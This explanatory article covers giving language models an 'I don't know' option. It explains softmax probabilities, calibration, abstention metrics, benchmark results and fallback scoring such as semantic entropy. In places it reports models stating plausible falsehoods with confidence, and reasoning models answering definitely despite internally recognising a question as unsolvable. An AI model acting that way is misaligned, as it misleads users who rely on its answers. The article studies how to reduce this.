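# Giving language models an "I don't know" option when their token probabilities are low

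## Token probabilities and the option to say "I don't know"

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. It answers factual questions the same way, whether or not its training data contained the fact. Even if the word that determines the answer had a very low probability, the finished sentence will read as confidently as a correct one.

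One remedy is an abstention option, which gives the system an explicit way to respond "I don't know" when its token probabilities are low. The several ways to build one differ in how closely the option depends on those probabilities, which measure something narrower than most people expect.

### From logits to token probabilities

For each token in the vocabulary, the last layer of the network produces a raw number, the logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. Operators can also set a temperature *T*, which divides every logit beforehand. With *z* for the logits, the probability of token *i* is

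$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a question has four candidate answers of one token each, with logits of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 4, 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and at a temperature of 2 they flatten to 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. The order of the answers stays the same at every temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top answer, and the model in effect always picks its most probable token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit has meaning only relative to the others.

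Software usually reports the logarithm of the probability instead. Raising *e* to the power of the log-probability converts it back (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025), so −0.11 corresponds to 90%, −0.92 to 40% and −3.0 to 5%. OpenAI and DeepSeek return these values through their programming interfaces, but in late 2025 they did so for no more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only along the sequence the model wrote. A developer using such an interface sees only the top of the distribution and has to treat the rest as a single group.

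Each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it, including the user's question. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. That product shrinks as answers get longer, so any system that evaluates whole answers needs a rule for combining the token probabilities.

### What a token's probability measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The probability it assigns to a token therefore estimates how likely that token is to come next, rather than how likely the resulting claim is to be true.

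A token probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate with two sentences about lakes in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, with a probability of 5% on "Finland", that is a warning sign, since only one country fits and the model has put 95% elsewhere. If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", with 5% on "lakes", the low probability reflects the many ways the sentence could have continued. The other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" or "people", all of which are compatible with Sweden having beautiful lakes. In the standard terms, which the paper uses, the doubt about "Finland" is mostly epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance, and the doubt about "lakes" is mostly aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability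 of text.

Even a question with a single right answer has this problem, because the answer can be written in many ways. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 which nation in North America is the most populous. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because the rarer form shared the probability of one concept with "United States" and all the other common forms. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this competition cannot change which listed answer wins as long as the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If the top two have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20, the gap is 0.35, so the 0.25 on unlisted strings cannot change the winner.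 If they have 0.15 and 0.10, the gap is only 0.05, and the 0.75 on unlisted strings could change it.

Conversely, a falsehood can get a high probability if people repeat it often enough, because models, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, learn what people tend to write.

Lettered multiple choice removes much of the problem of different wordings splitting an answer's probability, because a label such as "(B)" has no synonyms. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models labelled candidate answers and measured the probability of each label. The large models' label probabilities matched the frequency of right answers well. The researchers would not have expected this if the models hadn't seen the options, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would then compete for probability. A token probability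 can therefore approximate the chance that an answer is right, but only when the format leaves the model little to be uncertain about except the fact.

### Hallucination, abstention, calibration and discrimination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. OpenAI's definition does not include probability, and a model can hallucinate whether its token probabilities are high or low.

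Some newer models guess much less. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and the next lowest is 11%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, so when Gemini 4 Argon failed to give the right answer, it almost always declined or answered only in part.

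*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer and treats it as a spectrum, from full abstention ("I don't know") to partial abstention ("I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..."). Whoever grades an experiment has to decide how to classify partial abstentions. The survey also covers refusals on grounds of safety or values, which are separate from low confidence.

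The other two terms describe a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely an answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their absolute values.

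A score can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers four questions and gives its two right answers scores of 0.99 and 0.98 and its two wrong answers 0.97 and 0.96. The scores discriminate perfectly, but they are badly calibrated because they average above 0.97 when only half the answers are right. Another model also gets two right but scores all four answers 0.50. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. The first model's AUROC is 1.0, and the second's is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

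An abstention system needs discrimination more than it needs calibration. A developer with some labelled questions can find the cut-off just below 0.98 that makes the badly calibrated model flawless. Calibration matters to someone who wants to set a cut-off at 0.75 and have it correspond to a 75% chance of being correct. Adjusting the temperature can sometimes restore calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns a raw next-token predictor into an assistant. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, and a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations.

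### Versions of the option

The simplest way to offer an "I don't know" option is to add a choice such as "(E) uncertain" to a multiple-choice question. The model can then select it like any other choice.

Open questions have no list of answers to choose from, so the developer instead tells the model in the prompt that it may, or should, say "I don't know" when it is unsure. The instruction can name a level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues state the scoring rule next to the question. For instance, the prompt might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct.

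A developer who can train the model can build in an "I don't know" response, either by fine-tuning on examples where that is the target answer or by adding a new token to the vocabulary. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a special token, [IDK], and continued pretraining so that probability would move to it from wrong predictions. For example, a model that would have completed "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" is meant to produce [IDK] instead.

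The remaining version, the external fallback, does not change the model. A separate program reads the log-probabilities of the answer, computes a confidence score and replaces the answer with "uncertain" if the score is below a threshold. Cohen and colleagues used a minimal fallback as a baseline. It counted an answer as uncertain unless the probability of the answer's first token exceeded a fixed value, which they tuned on separate development questions.

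Only the external fallback uses the log-probabilities directly when the system answers; the [IDK] method uses them during training. In all the other versions, "I don't know" is a piece of text with its own probability, and it appears only if it is more probable than the answers. The softmax function handles it like any other text. Its probability depends partly on how common the phrase is, and Holtzman and colleagues observed that models often give such generic responses a high probability for this reason. Synonyms such as "I'm not sure" and "unknown" can also lower its probability by taking a share of the total.

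### The option as a competing answer

The four answers from before, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, can illustrate this competition. In the simplest case, adding an "uncertain" option doesn't change the answers' logits. The option has relative weight *w* if its exponentiated logit is *w* times the sum of the four answers' exponentiated logits. Adding it multiplies the total by 1 + *w*, so each answer's probability falls from *p* to *p*/(1 + *w*), and the option gets *w*/(1 + *w*).

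| Weight *w* | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | "Uncertain" | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | answer 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 | answer 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.286 | tie |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.375 | "uncertain" |

Every entry in a row has the same denominator, so the "I don't know" option has the highest probability exactly when *w* exceeds the best answer's original probability. A fixed *w* therefore acts as a threshold. At *w* = 0.60, the system abstains on this question, but it answers another question where the best answer's original probability was 0.90, because that answer now has a probability of 0.56 and the option has 0.375.

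If the probabilities were also calibrated, one could derive the right *w* from the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues show that if a wrong answer loses *L* points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 0.75, and an option with *w* = 0.75 would apply that rule.

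The threshold exists only if the system picks the most probable choice. Under random sampling at a temperature of 1, the option's probability is *w*/(1 + *w*), however probability is divided among the answers. With *w* = 0.60, the system would abstain 37.5% of the time on every question, including the one where the best answer had a probability of 0.90. Lowering the temperature brings the behaviour closer to a threshold again.

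Real models may not satisfy the assumptions. Adding a choice or instruction changes the text before the answer, and every token probability depends on that text, so all the logits can change. There is also no reason for *w* to stay the same across questions. Ideally it would rise when the model doesn't know the answer, which is the aim of the [IDK] training, but it could just as well vary with wording or subject.

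Kadavath and colleagues tested a related case by replacing the last option in the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against the new option. Giving it 20 worked examples did not help. The result applies only partly to an "uncertain" option, which describes the model's own state rather than the other answers, and these were 2022 models. Still, it shows that models can give a listed option far too little weight. Only testing can show how closely current models' choices follow their probabilities.

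### Unknown and unanswerable questions

Some of the questions used in abstention experiments have an answer that the model doesn't know. For example, when OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.003, and that low probability would correctly signal that the model doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues link such errors to how often a fact occurs in the training data. In their stylised model of pretraining, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a language model should get at least about 20% of all birthday facts wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

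Other questions are ones that nobody could answer. "Who won the match?" is unanswerable if nobody has named a match, and no record exists of what Julius Caesar dreamed on his tenth birthday. Wen and colleagues attribute these failures to the query rather than to the model's knowledge, and they note that answerability is difficult to capture through model confidence. The token probabilities may well be low on such a question, but they can also be high, because the model may give a familiar-looking reply to a familiar-looking question.

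Answerable and unanswerable questions also have to be graded differently. Abstaining is always right on an unanswerable question, so a system that abstained on everything would get full marks on a set of them. On an answerable question, it depends on whether that particular model knows the answer. The experimenter has to find out what the model would have answered without the option, and the result is often a matter of degree. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct to measure whether the model knew the answer. A question with 20 correct answers out of 30 is neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, and abstaining on it withholds a correct answer two times in three.

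## Measuring whether the option reduces wrong answers

A system that answers fewer questions gives fewer wrong answers, even if it skips questions at random. A fall in wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that an "I don't know" option works. The option is only useful if the system abstains more often on questions it would get wrong than on questions it would get right.

### Random and targeted abstention

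Suppose a model would get 50 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it abstains on a random half, its wrong answers drop from 50 to about 25, but about half of its remaining answers are still wrong, so a user has no more reason to trust them than before. If it instead abstains on 40 of the questions it would get wrong and 10 of those it would get right, it still answers 50 questions, but only 10 of its answers are wrong.

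Coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer, is 50% with both random and targeted abstention. The error rate among those answers is 50% with random abstention and 20% with targeted abstention.

A low error rate among answers can hide a large loss of correct ones. If the same model abstained on 49 of the questions it would get wrong and 40 of those it would get right, it would give 11 answers with one mistake, an error rate of 9%, but would withhold four fifths of its correct answers.

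Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, a study of prompts that encourage abstention, use two measures that bring out this loss. The error capture rate is the share of would-be wrong answers that the system withholds. Correct answer retention is the share of would-be right answers that it still gives. They combine the two into a single number:

$$J = \text{capture} + \text{retention} - 1$$

*J* is 1 if the system withholds every wrong answer and no right ones. It is 0 if the system withholds equal shares of its would-be right and wrong answers, and negative if it withholds a larger share of the right ones. Statisticians call it Youden's *J* and use it to summarise how well a diagnostic test separates sick people from healthy ones, which is like measuring how well abstaining separates wrong answers from right ones.

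| Abstentions | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Capture | Retention | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 wrong, 25 right | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40 wrong, 10 right | 50% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 49 wrong, 40 right | 11% | 9% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The link between *J* and the error rate holds in general. If *a* is the share of questions the model would get right without abstaining, *E* is the capture rate and *R* is retention, then

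$$\text{error rate among answers} = \frac{(1-a)(1-E)}{(1-a)(1-E) + aR}$$

When *J* is 0, 1 − *E* equals *R*, and the fraction reduces to 1 − *a*, the model's original error rate. So as long as the system answers any questions, the error rate among its answers falls only if *J* is above 0.

*J* ignores how many right and wrong answers there were to start with. Suppose one model would get 50 of 100 questions right and another would get 90, and each has an option with a capture rate and a retention of 0.80, which gives a *J* of 0.60. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the option raises the weaker model's score from 0 to 30. It lowers the better model's score from 80 to 70, because it withholds 18 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an option therefore needs the raw counts as well.

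### The two-stage test

Computing capture and retention requires grading answers that the system withheld. Zong and colleagues obtain these answers with a two-stage test. The model can first answer each question or abstain. Whenever it abstains, the experimenter asks again and requires a best guess. The experimenter grades this guess, which a user would never see, only to learn whether the abstention withheld a right answer or a wrong one. Every question then has one graded answer and a record of whether the model gave it in the first stage. All the measures above can be computed by counting these results.

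An external fallback doesn't need the second stage, because the program already has the answer it replaced. A second stage would be pointless for unanswerable questions, since any guess is wrong. Zong and colleagues used only questions with verifiable answers and compared several prompts and confidence thresholds this way.

The forced guess may differ from the answer the model would have given without the option, because the model has just written "I don't know." If the model gets a question right only some of the time, chance also decides whether a single guess counts the abstention as a lost right answer or a prevented error. This randomness mostly averages out over thousands of questions, but a developer who wants to study individual abstentions should collect several guesses for each.

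### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test on two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, but used two separate runs instead of a follow-up question. They gave each model the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first with no extra instructions and then with a note saying that only right answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

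| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| o4-mini | guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

Without instructions, GPT-5-mini gave just over a quarter as many wrong answers as o4-mini. Much of that difference arose because GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions, which would have reduced its wrong answers whichever questions it skipped. The error rate among answered questions is a fairer comparison, and the gap is smaller, at 57% for GPT-5-mini and 79% for o4-mini.

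In the second run, when told to guess, GPT-5-mini got another 5.8% of all questions right. It had abstained on 63.2% of questions in the first run, so about 9% of the withheld answers would have been right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave. The model was clearly abstaining more often on questions it would have got wrong.

One can also estimate *J* by assuming that the questions GPT-5-mini got right without instructions are among those it got right when guessing. Retention is then 16.0/21.8, or about 73%. Wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 20.8%, so capture is also about 73%, and *J* is about 0.46. If the guessing version had answered the same number of questions but picked them at random, it would have given wrong answers to about 29% of all questions and right answers to about 8%. Random abstention would therefore have produced most of the fall in wrong answers. Choosing well made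 a larger difference, proportionally, to right answers, because the model kept 16% instead of 8%.

Other published figures for these models differ. In its 2025 article on hallucination, OpenAI reported an earlier test in which GPT-5-mini, under the name gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Of the answers it gave, 54% were wrong, close to the 57% in the later test, but its abstention rate was 11 percentage points lower. Comparisons between two systems are safest when the same people run both with the same prompt and settings.

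### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Without instructions, o4-mini scores 20.6% and GPT-5-mini scores 16.0%, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores higher, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. The first ranking therefore depended more on how often each model guessed than on its knowledge.

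Accuracy scoring rewards guessing because an abstention and a wrong answer both earn 0, while a right answer earns 1. The expected score for a guess is therefore the probability that it is right. OpenAI uses the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. Guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than the 0 for "I don't know". On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it would rank above a model that abstained on all of them.

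Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's beliefs about which responses are right. If a question has a finite number of possible responses and at least one is right, then some response has a probability above zero of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof shows which strategy maximizes a model's expected score. It doesn't establish that training on such scores made any particular model guess. For that step, the researchers rely on the observation that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by benchmark results.

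They also tested whether a developer who follows accuracy would reject a method that reduces hallucination. The method generates two answers, asks the same model whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it lowered the share of right answers from 71% to 61%. A score that deducts one point for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Accuracy fell and the penalised score rose for the three other models too, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (Stating the scoring rule in the prompt removed the conflict, because the models could then guess when guessing was free.)

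To find out how common accuracy-style scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. The benchmarks included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. A model grading on this scale could score a partly invented answer above an honest "I don't know".

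Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that doesn't measure how often a model answers wrongly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

### AA-Omniscience and what a hallucination rate divides by

Some benchmarks do treat an abstention differently from a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for those four counts, the main score is

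$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A wrong answer cancels a right one, and an abstention scores 0. Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, so a model that abstained on every question would have placed fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Different sources use the name "hallucination rate" for different fractions. OpenAI's article uses it for wrong answers divided by all questions. The AA-Omniscience rate, which is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, is

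$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The error rate among answers isn't either. The same models look very different depending on which of the three fractions is calculated for the SimpleQA runs without instructions.

| Wrong answers divided by | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | 77% |
| answers given | 57% | 79% |
| all responses that were not correct | 25% | 97% |

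The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is a reasonable measure of a model's tendency to guess, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how far to trust an answer. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 at its high setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Haiku abstained far more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable: leaving out partly correct answers, about 58% of them were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.

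The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 50. Its hallucination rate is 10/(10 + 50), or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it had skipped, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate rises to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before and the error rate among its answers has fallen from 20% to 11%.

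This matters when reading the scores of recent models, which answer many more questions correctly than those of 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. About 24% of all questions received a wrong answer, or roughly a quarter of those it attempted, so the hallucination rate does not mean that most of its answers were false. Its predecessor, Fable 5, got 65.4% right and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The newer model's shares of right and wrong answers were each about 1.8 percentage points higher, so the two models' net scores were level.

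Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in version 1.1 of the benchmark, from October 2026. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. On Artificial Analysis' v1.1 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Readers can estimate the share of wrong answers for Carbon and Fable from the published scores.

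| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Carbon scores higher. The two would score the same if the penalty were about half that, and Fable 5.1 would score higher if it were smaller.

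AA-Omniscience has no second stage, so we can't tell from its results how many right answers Carbon withheld. Carbon's accuracy is about nine points below Fable's, and some of that gap could be facts that Carbon knew but declined to give. The same doubt applies to any model with a very low hallucination rate, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

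Artificial Analysis now includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. With these weights, guessing instead of abstaining can lower a model's score. A model with 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% abstentions gets 6 index points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50%. If it guessed on the questions it had skipped and got a quarter of them right, it would get 6.5 points for accuracy but none for its hallucination rate, which would rise to 100%. Its total would fall from 8.5 to 6.5, whereas its score would have risen if only accuracy counted.

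### AbstentionBench

The questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on questions that a model should not answer definitively. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything except the final question from ordinary problems.

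The benchmark's main measure is abstention recall, which is the number of correct abstentions divided by the number of questions on which a model should abstain. Recall resembles the error capture rate, but the dataset determines its denominator, whereas the capture rate's denominator is the number of questions that a particular model would get wrong. The benchmark has no hallucination rate.

A model that always abstains would have a recall of 100%, so Kirichenko and colleagues included answerable questions and also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so they concentrated on recall. But precision doesn't measure how many right answers a model still gives. If 90 out of 100 questions call for abstention, a model that abstains on all 100 has a precision of 90% and has withheld every right answer it could have given. The questions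 are also labeled without regard to what the model knows, so "I don't know" counts as a mistake on an answerable question even when the model doesn't know the answer.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Meta's Llama models did hardly better than small ones. Training models to reason at length lowered recall, by an average of 24% in two such models compared with the ordinary assistants they were derived from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones and still fail to abstain.

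A small language model labeled which responses were abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. That is accurate enough to support a difference between nearly perfect and nearly zero, but small gaps between models are less reliable. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 abstain on such questions.

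## Replacing low-probability answers with a fallback

The program behind an external fallback works in five steps:

1. Request the answer together with the log-probability of each token.
2. Find the tokens that carry the answer and ignore the rest.
3. Combine their log-probabilities into one confidence score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold.
5. If the score is below the threshold, show "uncertain" instead of the answer, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model.

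The developer has to choose a score and a threshold, and the same threshold can have very different effects with different scores.

### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest score is the product of the answer tokens' probabilities. Programs usually add the log-probabilities instead, which is equivalent. If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, their log-probabilities are −0.11, −0.51 and −0.05. These sum to −0.67, which corresponds to a probability of 0.51.

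The geometric mean divides the sum by the number of tokens *n* before converting it back:

$$\text{geometric mean} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

The geometric mean for the same answer is 0.80. Many papers report its reciprocal, perplexity, which is 1.25 here and rises as confidence falls. Two cruder scores are the lowest token probability, 0.60 here, and the probability of the first token, 0.90. With a threshold of 0.75, the answer passes on the geometric mean and the first-token score but not on the product or the lowest token probability.

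Two longer answers show the differences. The first has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. The second has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99 except the fourth, which has a probability of 0.10.

| Score | Three tokens | Twenty tokens | Ten tokens, one doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.51, blocked | 0.67, blocked | 0.09, blocked |
| Geometric mean | 0.80, passes | 0.98, passes | 0.79, passes |
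| Minimum | 0.60, blocked | 0.98, passes | 0.10, blocked |
| First token | 0.90, passes | 0.98, passes | 0.99, passes |

The product blocks the twenty-token answer only because it is long. The geometric mean corrects for length, but it lets the ten-token answer through even if the improbable token is the year the user asked for. The minimum blocks that answer, but it would also block one whose only improbable token was an unusual word choice. The first-token score suits lettered options and one-word answers, but it measures only the probability of "The" in "The capital is Canberra".

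Researchers disagree about whether to correct for answer length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, average the token log-probabilities, which they note has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested the sum and the average on 15 combinations of model and question set. The sum was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in 12, and the average was better in the other three, all with Gemma-7B. Developers should therefore try both on the model they are using.

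The score also depends on which tokens are included. Suppose the model writes "The answer is" before the three-token answer and a full stop after it, and each of those four extra tokens has a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean over all seven tokens is 0.90 instead of 0.80, although the probabilities of the answer's tokens haven't changed. Asking for the answer alone, or in a fixed format, makes those tokens easier to identify.

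Written reasoning causes a related problem. Once a model has written "so it must be Canberra", the word "Canberra" in its final answer will likely have a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

### Grouping answers by meaning

All four scores measure the probability of one wording. Suppose a model would answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital of France is Paris" 20% and "Lyon" 10%. A fallback based on the product, with a threshold of 0.75, would block even the most probable wording, although the model's answer is Paris 90% of the time.

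Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, adds those wordings together. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, and here the distribution is over meanings. The program samples several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments, and records their probabilities. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which it checks with another language model. Finally, it adds up the probabilities within each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes

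$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\log P(c)$$

where *P*(*c*) is the total for group *c*. In the Paris example, the entropy over the four separate texts is 1.28. After grouping, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, and the entropy falls to 0.33. It would be 0 if every sample had the same meaning. Higher values mean more uncertainty, so the system abstains when the score is above the threshold.

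The method also works without log-probabilities. In the discrete version, *P*(*c*) is the share of samples in the group, so nine samples for Paris and one for Lyon also give 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the result by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that scores range from 0 to 1 and can be compared between systems that draw different numbers of samples. With ten samples, 0.33 becomes 0.14.

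The main drawback is the extra computation needed to generate several answers per question, typically 5 to 20 according to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), and to compare them. Farquhar and colleagues save some comparisons by checking each new answer against only one member of each existing group. Ten answers then need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a small classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activations can avoid most of the 5- to 10-fold overhead, but only a developer with access to those activations can use it. Nguyen and colleagues drop the comparisons and estimate entropy from the probabilities of the most likely samples, though they still generate ten samples.

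Grouping can also go wrong. One of Farquhar and colleagues' example questions asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer got high entropy. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme found such grouping noisy, so in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* they instead asked a language model to list the distinct answers in a single call.

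Semantic entropy is computed over the whole set of samples, but the decision to use a fallback concerns one particular answer. If the samples split between two answers, the score is the same whichever one the system is about to show. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* and instead count how many of ten extra samples agree with the answer the user would see.

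Neither method can detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could in principle detect such errors, because an answer can have a low probability even when all the samples agree. But when ten samples have the same meaning, the low probability may only reflect that the answer can be phrased in many ways.

### Scoring the claims in a long answer

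A biography of several paragraphs can contain one false date among dozens of true statements. A single score for the whole text can't show where the error is, and replacing the whole text with "uncertain" would discard the true statements too. Scoring each token is too fine-grained, because most tokens don't assert anything alone. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes claim-level methods as a compromise between these two approaches.

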